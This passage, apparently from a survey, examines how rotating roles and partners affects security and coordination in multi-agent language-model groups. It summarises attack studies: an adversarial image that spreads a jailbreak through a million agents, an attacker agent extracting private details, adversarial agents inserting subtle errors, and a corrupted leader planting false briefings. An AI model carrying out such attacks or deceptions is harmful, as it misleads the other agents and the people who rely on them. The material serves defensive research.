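- In a Sybil attack, the attacker runs many relays and waits for the service to choose one. Every replacement is another chance for the attacker, so slow rotation is better.
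- In a compromise attack, the attacker identifies a relay already in use and breaks into it. This takes time and risks discovery, so fast rotation is better, for the same reason that short terms help against adaptive attackers.

If a position has $v$ relays and goes through $r$ rotations, the chance of choosing at least one hostile relay is $1-(1-f)^{vr}$, according to the Tor Project's *Vanguard Rotation Statistics*. The table shows how long a Sybil attacker must wait for an even chance of getting into each position.

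| Position | Relays | Term | With 1% of the network | With 5% | With 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 4 | 30–60 days | 2.2 years | 180 days | 90 days |
| Third | 6 | 1–48 hours | 16 days | 4 days | 2.6 days |

An attacker can therefore get into the third position within days or weeks just by waiting, but this reveals only the relays in the second position. Waiting to get into the second position takes months or years. To get there faster, the attacker has to break into one of the revealed relays and risk discovery.

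Exactly how long each relay stays is random. For the third position, the software draws two times between 1 and 48 hours and uses the longer one, so about three quarters of the relays stay for more than a day. This slows a Sybil attack, but an attacker who identifies a relay cannot rule out that it will leave within hours.

Full Vanguards makes circuits longer and slower, so Tor uses the lighter *Vanguards-Lite* by default. It adds only a set of four relays in the second position and keeps each for 1 to 22 days, or about two weeks on average. An attacker who controls a tenth of the network has an even chance of getting a relay into that set within a month. The Tor Project advises against much longer terms because they would give attackers more reason to pressure relay operators. *The Cost of Stability* (2026), which describes an attack on onion services through their long-lived circuits,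 gives the range of terms as 1 to 12 days.

A group of agents could follow the same rule by giving an agent with valuable secrets a few lasting partners and keeping terms short for roles that are easy to identify and attack. Tor's numbers do not apply to agents, however, because an attacker may corrupt an agent much faster than a relay, and because Tor has a large pool of relays. In a group of six agents with one attacker, an agent with four lasting partners would have an 80% chance of having the attacker among them.

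### Infections that spread through random pairs

The exposure formula assumes that an agent harmed by the attacker does not then harm others. If the attack can spread, rotation is more dangerous because each victim also meets new partners.

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) demonstrated this with up to a million agents running LLaVA-1.5, an early model that could read both images and text. In each round, the researchers paired the agents at random, with one as questioner and the other as answerer. The questioner chose an image from its memory and sent it with a question, and the answerer saved the image. The researchers put a specially designed image into one agent's memory. The image made agents choose it in almost any conversation and produce harmful output. After 27 to 31 rounds, it had infected nearly all the million agents.

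Let $x$ be the share of agents that carry the image, $\beta$ the chance that a questioner carrying it infects its partner, and $\gamma$ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, for instance because newer images have filled its memory. The share of carriers then changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{\beta x(1-x)}{2} - \gamma x$$

The infection term is divided by two because only half of the agents are questioners in each round. While carriers are rare, each infects $\beta/2$ others per round and stays infected for $1/\gamma$ rounds on average, so it infects $\beta/(2\gamma)$ others in total. If $\beta \le 2\gamma$, that total is at most one and the infection dies out. Otherwise the share of carriers settles at $1-2\gamma/\beta$. With $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.1$, for example, each early carrier infects four others, and the infection settles at 75% of the group.

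A larger group gives little protection, because the time needed to infect it grows only with the logarithm of its size. If every exposure infects and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

Fixed links would slow the infection in a large group. On a ring, the infection could reach only two new agents per round, so it would need about 500,000 rounds to reach a million agents even if every message infected its recipient. But on a ring of six, it would reach every agent within three rounds, so a small group would gain very little from fixed links.

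*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, May 2026) uses the same random pairing and threshold, but helps agents recover instead of limiting their contacts. Earlier defenses spread a harmless image that was more contagious than the harmful one, which made all the agents' conversations alike. In the new method, each agent simulates future conversations between several personas. If the personas keep choosing the same image and giving similar responses, the method treats the agent as infected. It then restores an earlier version of the agent's memory, or repeatedly splits the memory in half to find the harmful image.

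This cut the highest cumulative infection rate from over 95% to below 5.47%, so a group whose agents keep changing partners can contain an infection if it cleans their memories quickly enough. But the method detects infected agents by their repetitive behavior, so an attack that let agents behave normally most of the time might be harder to detect.

### How partner turnover keeps an infection alive

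Muller and Bauch (2010), in *When Do Sexual Partnerships Need to Be Accounted for in Transmission Models*, modeled the spread of human papillomavirus (HPV) among people with at most one partner at a time. They varied how often couples separated, and therefore how long partnerships lasted, but kept the total number of couples, the frequency of sex and the chance of transmission the same.

When couples rarely separated, the virus died out. Contact between two infected partners caused no new infections, and both had recovered by the time they met anyone else. When couples separated more often, some people met a new partner while still infectious. Past a certain rate of separation, the virus persisted, and at very high rates about 12% of women were infected at any given time.

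When Muller and Bauch made couples separate faster without making new couples form faster, more people were single, and infection prevalence first rose but eventually fell. For agents, this suggests leaving a gap between partners and using it to clear anything the last partner may have planted.

HPV differs from an infection among agents in ways that affect how much lasting pairs help. People in the model are immune for a while after they recover, but an agent that deletes a malicious message may accept it again from the same partner. Agents also often have several neighbors at once, so an infection can spread through a connected group even if no links change.

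The effect of rotation also depends on how fast the attack spreads. Leung and Diekmann (2016) explain in *Dangerous connections* that a model can treat the network as fixed when a disease spreads much faster than partnerships change. If agents forward a malicious message at once, it may reach everyone before the next reshuffle, so how long each assignment lasts makes little difference. Rotation adds more risk when the message stays in an agent's memory for many rounds, because each new partner gives it another chance to spread.

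### Secrets and distance from the attacker

Even without an infection, an agent's position affects how much private information an attacker can get from it. In *Topology Matters* (December 2025), Liu, Cao and colleagues gave one agent a document containing invented personal details. A second agent, the attacker, tried to obtain them by presenting its questions as part of the group's task. After up to ten rounds, the researchers measured the share of the details they could recover from the attacker's final message.

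On a ring of six agents running Llama-3.1-70B, the results were as follows.

| Distance between attacker and target | Details leaked |
|---|---|
| Neighbors | 29.49% |
| Two steps apart | 15.38% |
| Opposite each other | 6.09% |

The leak was also large, at 26% to 31%, in a star when either the attacker or the target was the hub, compared with 13% when both were leaves. It averaged 25% in a complete graph, where all agents are neighbors.

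These percentages depend heavily on the model and the type of information. With GPT-4o, groups of six leaked only 2% to 5% on average in every topology. Times and places leaked most easily, while details such as credit card numbers hardly leaked, so the table does not show how likely a password is to leak.

Liu and colleagues kept every agent in place, so the effect of reshuffling has to be inferred from their results. In a random arrangement of a six-agent ring, the attacker has a 40% chance of being next to a given agent. If the group draws a new random arrangement for each task, the chance that the two have been neighbors at least once rises to 92% after five tasks and over 99% after ten. In time, reshuffling would put every agent next to the attacker. A few rounds as neighbors might be enough for a leak, because most of the leakage in the experiments happened within the first three or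 four rounds.

If the target keeps the same secret throughout, rotation therefore turns a 40% chance of having the attacker as a neighbor into a near certainty. If the target receives a new secret for each task and deletes the old one, the average leak would be about 19% per task whether the group reshuffles or keeps one randomly chosen arrangement. Reshuffling would then spread the loss over more agents, instead of leaving the attacker's initial neighbors with a 29% leak on every task.

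## Choosing agents by track record instead of by lot

The main alternative to random assignment is to give roles and influence to agents with good records and take them away from agents under suspicion. A lottery gives an agent that has failed fifty times the same chance as one that has never failed. Much of the evidence on selection by record comes from leader election in blockchains, where a failed leader is easy to notice.

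### Leaders with recent activity

A fixed cycle keeps returning the lead to crashed members. If three of ten members are down and the others wait five seconds for each, every trip around the cycle wastes at least 15 seconds. Groups of language models would lose more time because they respond more slowly.

*Be Aware of Your Leaders* (Cohen, Gelashvili and colleagues, 2021) proposes Carousel, a method that picks each leader from the members that took part in the latest decision. In a group that tolerates $f$ faulty members, every block carries the signatures of at least $2f+1$ members that endorsed it. Each member uses these signatures to work out the next leader for itself.

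1. If it has the block from the previous round, it lists the members that endorsed that block.
2. It removes the authors of the most recent blocks, up to $f$ of them.
3. It picks one of the remaining members by a fixed rule that everyone knows.
4. If it does not have the previous round's block, it follows the ordinary cycle.

Crashed members sign nothing, so they soon drop off the list. The second step forces some rotation among the active members, because Byzantine members could otherwise keep the leader role among themselves.

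Cohen and colleagues added Carousel to HotStuff, the leader-based protocol described earlier, and compared it with a fixed cycle of leaders. With 50 members and no faults, Carousel more than doubled throughput, because slow and distant members led less often. With ten members and no faults, the two performed about the same. When three of the ten had crashed, Carousel had 20 times the cycle's throughput and about a fifth of its latency.

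These experiments included only crashes. Against Byzantine members, Carousel's proven guarantee is weaker than the cycle's. In a group of seven with two Byzantine members, a cycle gives honest members the lead in five turns out of seven, while Carousel is guaranteed only one honest block in about 12 rounds. This is a worst-case bound, so Carousel may do much better in practice.

### Earning trust before an attack

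A Byzantine member can pass a test of recent activity by voting promptly, then stall the group when it becomes leader. Carousel does little to discourage this. A leader that stalls adds no block, so the rule that excludes recent block authors does not apply to it, and its next prompt vote can make it eligible again.

In *Reputation-Based Leader Election under Partial Synchrony*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to make this attack harder to carry out with a method called Sliding Window Leader Election (SWLE). Members still take turns as leader, but the group skips any member with less than one point. Each member keeps its own scores for all the others, and everyone starts with one point. In a group of $n$ members, the scores change as follows:

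| Event | Change in score |
|---|---|
| A member becomes leader | −1 |
| Its proposal succeeds | +1 |
| It runs out of time as leader | −$n$ |
| It is among the first $2f+1$ voters | +1/$n$ |
| 300 rounds pass (or $10n$, if that is more) | +1 for everyone |

Scores cannot fall below zero. A successful leader breaks even, while one that stalls usually loses its entire score. Regaining a point takes a long time because each member counts votes only in the rounds it led itself. In a group of 16, an offender would need roughly 256 rounds of prompt voting to regain one point from any one member. The periodic free point lets honest members return if they lost their scores because of network trouble, but it also lets offenders return.

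The main experiment had 16 members and lasted 2,000 rounds. The Byzantine members had the fastest connections, voted quickly to build up their scores and disrupted the group when they led. Under the cycle, they did not need to vote and waited for their turns to lead.

| | One Byzantine: cycle | One Byzantine: SWLE | Three Byzantine: cycle | Three Byzantine: SWLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a Byzantine leader | over 6% | under 2% | about 19% | about 7.5% |
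| Operations per second | 1,260 | 5,300 | 330 | 1,100 |
| Average latency | 0.96 s | 0.23 s | 3.7 s | 1.1 s |

Liu and colleagues did not test a lottery. SWLE would probably beat one in this experiment too, because a uniform draw would, on average, let the attackers lead as often as the cycle did.

An earlier reputation system, ABSE, did about as badly as the cycle against these attackers. But when three members crashed, ABSE processed 11,300 operations per second and SWLE only 4,500. A scoring rule that removes crashed members quickly may therefore do little against members that vote well but lead badly. ABSE also let the attackers lower honest members' scores. By voting first, they took places that would have earned honest members credit, and for a while nobody had a high enough score to lead.

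Liu and colleagues explain that no reputation system can identify every attacker and exclude it permanently. Network delays sometimes make honest members look bad, so the system has to let suspects recover. A Byzantine member that behaves well is also indistinguishable from an honest one. Once the network is stable, SWLE does guarantee that honest members lead at least as often as they would under the cycle.

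SWLE penalizes running out of time most heavily. This matters for language models because a leader that proposed a plausible wrong answer and got it accepted would break even, just like an honest leader. SWLE also normally chooses each leader at least $n$ rounds in advance. This gives an adaptive attacker very little notice when a round takes milliseconds, but if 16 agents each led a one-minute task, the attacker would have at least 16 minutes.

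### Scoring the contributions of language-model agents

Judging an agent's answer is harder than noticing that a server has stopped. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, use another language model to do it. Every agent starts with a credibility score, for example 0.5. After each question, the group receives a reward $r$ between −1 and 1 for its final answer, and a judge reads the discussion and estimates each agent's contribution $c$. The new score is

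$$\text{score}_t = \text{score}_{t-1}\,(1+\eta\, c\, r)$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast scores change. A coordinator, which is also a language model, sees the scores when it combines the agents' answers.

The paper's worked examples follow a slightly different rule. With five agents, the average contribution is 0.2, and each agent's score changes according to how far its contribution is from that average. An agent that contributed 0.4 to a wrong answer lost about 2% of its score, while agents that contributed nothing gained about 2%. At that rate, an agent's score would halve only after it had contributed this much to about 34 wrong answers. An attacker could also raise its score by staying quiet on questions the group was likely to get wrong.

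In the main experiments, three of the five agents were adversaries instructed to introduce subtle errors. The agents ran small models, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. In one setup, the system drew six links between agents at random for every question, so agents kept changing partners. With Qwen2.5 7B, adding credibility scores raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5% on school math problems and from 17.5% to 43% on multiple-choice questions about mathematics and statistics.

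Both versions redrew the links, so the comparison shows what the credibility scores added to random reshuffling, but not what the reshuffling itself added. The paper also tests a chain that places agents in order of credibility, but this differs from the random graph in more than whether the links change. With Qwen2.5 and credibility scores, the chain did worse than the random graph on the school math problems (60%) and better on the multiple-choice questions (52%).

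On the school math problems, majority voting did better than the scores, even though most of the agents were adversarial. Some attackers switched to the right answer during the discussion, and Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that errors in judging mathematical reasoning corrupted the scores. The choice of judge also mattered, since replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy on these problems by 54%.

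An attacker who controlled the judge could raise or lower any agent's influence, so the judge is itself a central target. Ebrahimi and colleagues also point out that if a much stronger judge is available, it may be better to give that judge the task directly.

The adversarial agents in this study had instructions to mislead from the start, so the results do not show what happens when an attacker first earns a high score. In the study by Abedini and colleagues, an attacker did earn trust first, by gaming the calibration questions, and random updates to its trust score largely stopped it.

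### Learned links and targeted checks

*TodyComm* tests groups of six agents that discuss a question for four rounds, with two to four of them turning adversarial in round 3 or 4. Before each new round, a small neural network reads the agents' earlier answers, including those from their neighbors, and gives every agent a value between 0 and 1. The system excludes agents with low values and scores each possible link by multiplying the values of the two agents it would connect. It then adds links from the highest score down, skipping any that would create a loop. Before the final decision, it updates the values again and uses them to weight the answers.

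The network learns from practice questions, where its reward depends on whether the final answer is right. The table shows accuracy for GPT-4.1-nano when four of the six agents turned adversarial.

| Questions | Random graph | Complete graph | TodyComm |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 42% | 41% | 65% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 36% | 37% | 81% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 68% | 66% | 83% |
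| Medicine (MedQA) | 42% | 42% | 58% |

With only two adversarial agents, TodyComm's lead was smaller, and it scored 61% on the medical questions, while two other methods that design or prune the graph scored 67%.

The paper describes the random graph as static, so it doesn't test reassignment. The random graph also let every agent contribute to the final decision, while TodyComm could leave out suspects, which probably explains much of the gap when attackers were the majority. TodyComm loses only two or three points of accuracy on MMLU when it builds its own links in random order, so most of its advantage must come from something else.

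TodyComm can react to an agent that has behaved well until the last round, because it uses the agent's latest message as well as its history. But it depends on having learned what an attack looks like. With another model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy on MMLU was 60% when a majority of agents were adversarial and the training conditions matched the test. It fell to 45% in one test where training used different questions, a different style of attack and fewer attackers.

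MAS-Shield, the auditing system described earlier, chooses which agents to check by their position in the network instead of their track record. It adds up three measures of how central each worker is: how many links it has, how often it connects other agents and how close it is to the rest. It then checks the 30% of workers with the highest totals. If it finds an error, it traces back through the messages that led to the error.

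Wang and colleagues found that checking central workers beat checking workers at random by about three points in both a chain and a tree, a smaller gain than in a star. Without an attack, their defense added 13.9% to the running time, while a majority-voting defense added 48.0%. The random baseline changed only which workers the system checked, not the workers' positions.

None of these three studies compares its method with random reassignment of roles or links under the same attack. The credibility scoring study comes closest because it includes reshuffled links, but it has no matching setup with fixed links.

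### Attacks that records and lotteries stop

Suppose a group of six agents does 600 tasks, each led by one agent. The group notices every failure and, if it uses records, permanently excludes the offender. The table compares a lottery among all six agents with two ways of using their records.

| Attack | Lottery among all six | Best record leads | Lottery among the best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent spoils every task it leads | about 100 tasks spoiled | at most 1 | at most 1 |
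| One agent behaves well until one chosen task | 17% chance of leading it | up to 100% | up to 33% |
| The attacker compromises one agent just before a chosen task | 17% chance of success | 100% | 33% |

Choosing agents by track record works much better than a lottery when an attacker causes many small, visible failures. A lottery works better when one decision matters far more than the rest, such as a large payment after hundreds of small ones. In a uniform lottery, an agent cannot improve its chances by behaving well, and an outsider cannot use high scores to decide which agent to attack. But an agent that the group has caught cheating keeps its one-in-six chance of being chosen until someone removes it from the pool.

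The group also has to identify correctly which agents failed. In a chain of harmless agents, MAS-Shield's full procedure wrongly flagged 2.6% of the cases it checked. If one flag meant permanent exclusion and false alarms occurred independently at that rate, an honest agent would have about an even chance of being excluded within 27 checks. Letting flagged agents regain their standing avoids this, but it also gives offenders another chance.

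An agent that is often right can still do harm, so some methods also limit agents that have become too influential, as PEAR does with its penalty.

### Drawing lots among trusted agents

Combining the two methods can keep known offenders out without making the next leader certain. *Shoal* (Spiegelman, Arun and colleagues, 2023) describes a blockchain system that draws its leaders pseudo-randomly, with better odds for validators that have performed well. Every validator starts with a high score, drops to a low score if the network has to skip its turn as leader, and regains the high score when a later turn succeeds. Validators with a low score can still be selected, so one that crashed temporarily can recover.

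With 50 validators and up to 16 failures, Shoal's latency was up to 65% lower than that of a version with neither reputation nor a leader in every round, the paper's other main improvement. Reputation helped by avoiding failed leaders. Spiegelman and colleagues designed it mainly for slow and crashed validators, which they consider much more common than Byzantine ones. Their experiments do not show how the weighted draw performs against a validator that behaves well before attacking. Validators compute the draw from shared information, so the next leader is not secret.

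Another way to combine the methods is to require a minimum score and then hold a secret draw. *A Fair and Lightweight Consensus Algorithm for IoT* (2025) proposes this for networks of connected devices. Only devices with a high reputation, for example at least 0.8 out of 1, are eligible for the voting committee, and a verifiable random function picks the members from among them. The paper argues that an attacker would need a lot of time and effort to reach the threshold and stay above it. That should deter attackers who need quick results, but not one who thinks a single attack is worth months of good behavior.

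*Merit-Based Sortition in Decentralized Systems* (2024) instead adjusts each participant's chance of selection according to past performance. The method is mainly meant to save computation without making results worse, so better performance would not by itself show that it resists attackers.

The odds in a weighted lottery depend on exactly how it uses the scores. *Committee selection in DAG distributed ledgers and applications* (2021) describes a lottery among the $k$ members with the highest reputations. Each gets a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, which the system multiplies by the member's share of the total reputation $r$:

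$$q_i = u_i\,\frac{r_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j}$$

The members with the highest results join the committee. If two members compete for one seat and one has twice the other's reputation, the member with the higher reputation wins 75% of the time, compared with two thirds of the time in a lottery proportional to reputation. A member that builds up its reputation before attacking therefore gains more than it would under a proportional lottery.

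The paper ultimately recommends choosing the members with the highest reputations instead of using a lottery, because admitting members with low reputations may reduce security. This is reasonable if reputation is hard to fake and members are hard to compromise, but it is risky against an adaptive attacker. If the five agents with the best records always form the committee, an attacker who compromises three of them has a majority. If the group secretly draws five from the best 20, an attacker who has to pick three agents before the draw gets all three onto the committee less than 1% of the time.

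No published experiment appears to have tested choosing language-model agents by lot from those above a reputation threshold while the system is under attack. Such a threshold could help the attacker. Suppose 20 of 100 agents are corrupted, and the threshold excludes 20 of the 80 honest agents because of ordinary mistakes. If it also excludes 15 of the corrupted agents because their records exposed them, a random committee of five has a corrupted majority only 0.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% without a threshold. But if all 20 corrupted agents have behaved well so far, they make up a quarter of the remaining pool, and the chance rises to 9.7%. A group that combines a threshold with a lottery should therefore set the threshold low enough that honest agents rarely fall below it.

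## What rotation costs in coordination

Rotation makes coordination harder even when nobody attacks. Other agents cannot plan around a leader they do not know yet, and a new leader does not know what the previous one learned. Agents leave the jobs they do best, and partners who will not meet again have less reason to help each other. However, short partnerships also make bribery harder.

### Planning around an unknown leader

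Ethereum's developers have publicly debated the first of these drawbacks. Some proposers offer preconfirmations, which are promises to include a user's transaction in a block they have not published yet. A proposer typically puts up a deposit, which it loses if it breaks the promise. The user gets an answer almost at once, but only if both know the proposer's turn is coming.

This matters most for networks built on top of Ethereum that let Ethereum's proposers order their transactions. If only some proposers take part, one of them may have the sole right to order those transactions for several slots before its own turn. Suppose validator A is due to propose in slot 8 and starts making promises in slot 5. If the schedule changes and another participating validator, B, gets slot 6, B can order the transactions differently and break A's promises.

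Until late 2025, Ethereum's schedule of validators could change shortly before an epoch of 32 slots began. Ethereum fixed the epoch's random seed in advance, but a validator's odds also depend on its effective balance, the part of its deposit that counts in the draw. Penalties or new deposits could still change that balance before the epoch began. *EIP-7917* (Oshitani and Drake, 2025) proposed calculating the schedule one epoch earlier and storing it in the chain's records, where other software can check it. Ethereum adopted the change in its Fusaka upgrade of December 2025. The change also stops validators from adjusting their balances after they see the seed, although nobody had found such an attack.

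In the public discussion of *EIP-7917* (2025), one developer estimated that the schedule would unexpectedly change less than once a year, and asked whether such a rare failure mattered. Another participant replied that any chance above zero was a problem for preconfirmation services as currently designed.

Another participant asked whether the change ruled out secret leader election. Oshitani and Drake argue that it does not. Designs such as Whisk also fix the order of leaders in advance, but encrypt it, and Ethereum could store an encrypted schedule in the same place. They also expect a planned reform to give the proposer's job to operators with better defenses, which would make secrecy less necessary. Supporters pointed out that anyone looking to attack known proposers could already see an almost exact schedule.

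*Future-Proofing Preconfirmations*, by Stouka and McMenamin, describes two ways a secret leader could still make promises. The leader could reveal itself early and give up its secrecy, or it could stay anonymous and prove cryptographically that it holds the slot, has a deposit at stake and is not on a blacklist. A contract would hold the leader's payment until the slot had passed. Stouka and McMenamin expect proposers to charge more for this extra complexity, and users could no longer easily avoid a proposer with a bad reputation.

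Secrecy and planning can coexist to some extent, because users need to know that someone reliable holds the slot, but not who it is. In a group of agents, the next leader could similarly post a one-time public key on a shared board, and the others could address questions to that key without knowing which agent holds it.

Even shorter notice leaves less room for planning. Stouka and McMenamin compare several proposals for choosing proposers by auction or lottery. A proposer chosen many slots ahead can make every kind of promise, but if it knows it will hold several slots in a row, it can also exploit the run for profit. A proposer chosen just after the previous block can make promises only during its own slot, and one chosen during the slot can't make any. Early notice helps users plan, but it also helps an adaptive attacker. All of this is reasoning about designs, and nobody appears to have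 measured how much short notice hinders planning in a group of language models.

### What a new leader does not know

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured the effect of lost context directly by interrupting a coding agent during 75 programming tasks and having a new agent finish each one from the same files. They interrupted most tasks at more than one point, which gave 181 handoffs. The table shows the results when both agents ran the same Qwen model. The number of steps is a rough guide to how long the work took.

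| What the new agent received | Tasks solved | Median steps | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 | 1,630,000 |
| Files and full record | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
| Files and a free-form summary | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |

The savings in steps and tokens also appeared with two other models as successors. The gains in tasks solved were less consistent, and for the two kinds of notes in this table they could be due to chance. Every successor was a new agent, so the experiment shows how much a briefing helps, but not how much the group would have saved by keeping the original agent.

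*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent taking over a task respects what has already happened. For example, if the previous agent has changed the address on an order, the new one should not change it again. Averaged across six models, the new agent met every requirement on 52% of 739 tasks when it received the full history, 46% when it received structured notes, and 36% when it received only the most recent part of the conversation, cut to the same length as the notes. The researchers selected tasks that depend on earlier events, so the losses in ordinary work may be smaller.

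Repeated handoffs cause further losses. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had agents play 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight games in a row and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one game each, and each passed the next one a note of at most 300 characters. With four of the six models tested, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth game. With the other two, it did only as well as the single agent did in its second or third game.

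Liu then separated the causes. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average score out of 5 in the later games under the ten sets of rules where the chain lost the most.

| How the group passes on what it learned | Score |
|---|---|
| Each note draws on the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| Each note draws on the full record | 3.47 |
| Each new agent reads the full record | 4.29 |
| The same agent continues | 4.24 |

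Changing the agent did not lower scores if the new one could read the full record. Most of the loss came from summarizing summaries. A rule that takes several games to work out is lost when no single agent has seen enough to state it. The loss was smaller over all 56 games, where the chain scored 3.77 and the single agent scored 4.41. Asking for better notes hardly helped, but letting the writer consult the full record raised the chain's score to 4.16.

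A group that rotates its leader should therefore keep a complete record and have each outgoing leader write its briefing from that record. The record may also help against attackers. When a note in Liu's chains contained a false statement, GPT-6.1 Sol repeated it in the next note 60% of the time and corrected it only 16% of the time. Those false statements were accidental, but a corrupted leader could insert one deliberately and influence the group after its term ends. If agents could add to the record but not alter it, later leaders could check the briefing against it. KC and Budathoki took a similar precaution by telling new agents to treat the briefing as historical evidence and verify it against the files.

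The order of leaders matters if their abilities differ. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) reports that a weaker coding model that takes over from a stronger one keeps much of the gain in quality at a lower cost, but that switching from weaker to stronger gives a worse trade-off between quality and cost. *AgentBaton* (2026) found that the best way to pass on the history also depends on the direction of the switch. Stronger models generally did at least as well when they received the history as a log file, while weaker ones often did better with it in their prompt. A random order of leaders produces handoffs in both directions, but a fixed order from strong to weak would be predictable.

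### Briefing a leader every round or every task

KC and Budathoki's experiment gives a rough idea of how much text a briefing adds to a prompt. A new agent's first prompt was typically about 7,200 characters long without a briefing, 10,000 with structured notes and 87,000 with the full record. At about four characters per token, these lengths equal 1,800, 2,500 and 21,750 tokens.

Suppose a task takes ten rounds. A leader that serves for the whole task reads 1,800 tokens to get started. If the leader changes every round, each of the nine later leaders needs a briefing too.

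| Leader changes | Structured notes | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 1,800 tokens | 1,800 tokens |
| Every round | 24,300 tokens | 197,550 tokens |

With structured notes, the extra 22,500 tokens are about 3% of the 660,000 that an agent in the experiment read to finish a task. With the full record, the extra reading is about 30%. Leaving out the briefing would increase total reading. The notes added about 700 tokens to the first prompt, but agents without them read nearly a million more tokens by the end.

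These figures count each briefing once. A model rereads its whole prompt on every call, so a leader that makes five calls in its round reads its briefing five times. A permanent leader similarly rereads its own growing history. Liu's result also means that short notes save fewer tokens, since each outgoing leader has to read the full record to write a good one. The group still saves tokens if the outgoing leader reads the record once and the next leader would otherwise have reread it on every call.

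Changing leaders between unrelated tasks adds almost no work, because any leader has to read the new task anyway. A group has reason to change leaders every round only if an adaptive attacker could compromise a leader before the task ends, or if one bad leader could ruin a whole task.

### Moving agents out of the jobs they do best

In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters which model does which job. They tested every pairing of four models as planner and executor on five kinds of task. The planner breaks down the problem, and the executor carries out the steps with tools. They compared each mixed team with a blend of single-model teams that cost the same.

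On software repairs, GPT-5.4 as planner and MiniMax-M2.7 as executor scored 44 points above the baseline for a team of its cost. With the roles swapped, the same two models scored 8.1 points below their baseline. The gap is large, but it is not exactly the accuracy lost by swapping, because the two teams cost different amounts and so had different baselines. On questions about company finances, every pairing scored close to its baseline because the four models were about equally good.

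Swapping roles can also increase costs. The executor typically cost six times as much per task as the planner, mostly because it had to read its tools' results. A rotation that sometimes makes the most expensive model the executor therefore costs more than one that always makes it the planner.

Agents that run the same model with the same tools lose much less when they rotate roles. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), GPT-4o mini did no better with a professional title than with no role. *AgentGroupChat-V2* (2025) found that roles did matter for the group as a whole. Going from two agents to five raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 53.5% when each agent had a different role, but lowered it from 34.5% to 31.5% when all of them were mathematics experts. Both results are compatible with rotating identical agents, because the group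 can keep the same set of roles and change only who holds each one.

When agents differ in ability, a group can rotate each job among only those that do it well, but the smaller pool makes each assignment easier to predict.

Giving up a specialist leader may hurt performance less than the leader's ability suggests, because groups often fail to use their experts. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams of language models did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than they could have by relying on their expert, even when the expert had been identified. The teams tended to compromise between all members' views, which also made them more robust to adversarial input.

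It can also be hard to tell which agents are good at their jobs. In the simulated office workflows of *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), the agent that maintained the knowledge base appeared to be the weakest. But it often worked near the end of a chain, and many of its failures began when earlier agents did not pass on the work or gave incomplete instructions. Replacing that agent would not have fixed these handoff errors, and more frequent handoffs would create more opportunities for them.

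### Partners who will not meet again

Economists study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by being selfish, but both do better if both cooperate than if both are selfish. When the same two people play repeatedly, each can reward or punish what the other did before, which gives both an incentive to cooperate. Changing partners removes most of that incentive. *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022) compared people who played 100 rounds with either fixed or shuffled partners. Players cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones.

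In larger groups, keeping the same partners may not be enough to sustain cooperation. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, put people in groups of about 20 and linked a fifth of all possible pairs. In each round, according to *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013), a player could pay 50 points per neighbor to give every neighbor 100 points, or do neither. The experiment compared fixed links, randomly reshuffled links and links that players could sometimes choose.

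Cooperation declined over time when links were fixed, when they were randomly reshuffled, and when players could reconsider only 10% of all pairs after each round. It stayed high when they could reconsider 30%, because players dropped selfish neighbors and formed links with generous ones. Random reshuffling changes partners just as often but doesn't let players avoid selfish ones.

*Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, a later experiment by Rand, Nowak and colleagues, helps explain why fixed links failed. It found that fixed links sustain cooperation if the benefit of helping a neighbor, divided by its cost, exceeds the number of neighbors. In the 2011 experiment, this ratio was 2 and each player started with about four neighbors, so the rule predicts the decline in cooperation. Cooperation also declined in the later experiment when the researchers shuffled players at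 random. Reshuffling therefore does the most harm in sparse groups, where fixed links would otherwise have kept people cooperating.

The loss may also fade with time. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, people with fixed neighbors cooperated more than half the time at first, but within about 25 rounds their rate fell to around 20%, roughly the same as for people whose neighbors changed every round. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (2013), which covers 1,529 people in 90 networks, suggests that a moderate rate of change works best when players choose their own partners. If links changed too slowly, people kept many links, including ones to selfish partners.

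Language-model agents do not reliably behave like people here. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with agents on two networks, one where everyone had four neighbors and one where the number ranged from two to 16. The table shows how often players cooperated when links stayed fixed and when they changed at random every round. The agents ran Llama 4, which the researchers chose from nine models because its average behavior was closest to people's.

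| Players and network | Fixed links | Random links |
|---|---|---|
| People, four neighbors each | 36.8% | 29.2% |
| Agents, four neighbors each | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| People, uneven network | 40.5% | 32.2% |
| Agents, uneven network | 31.4% | 36.1% |

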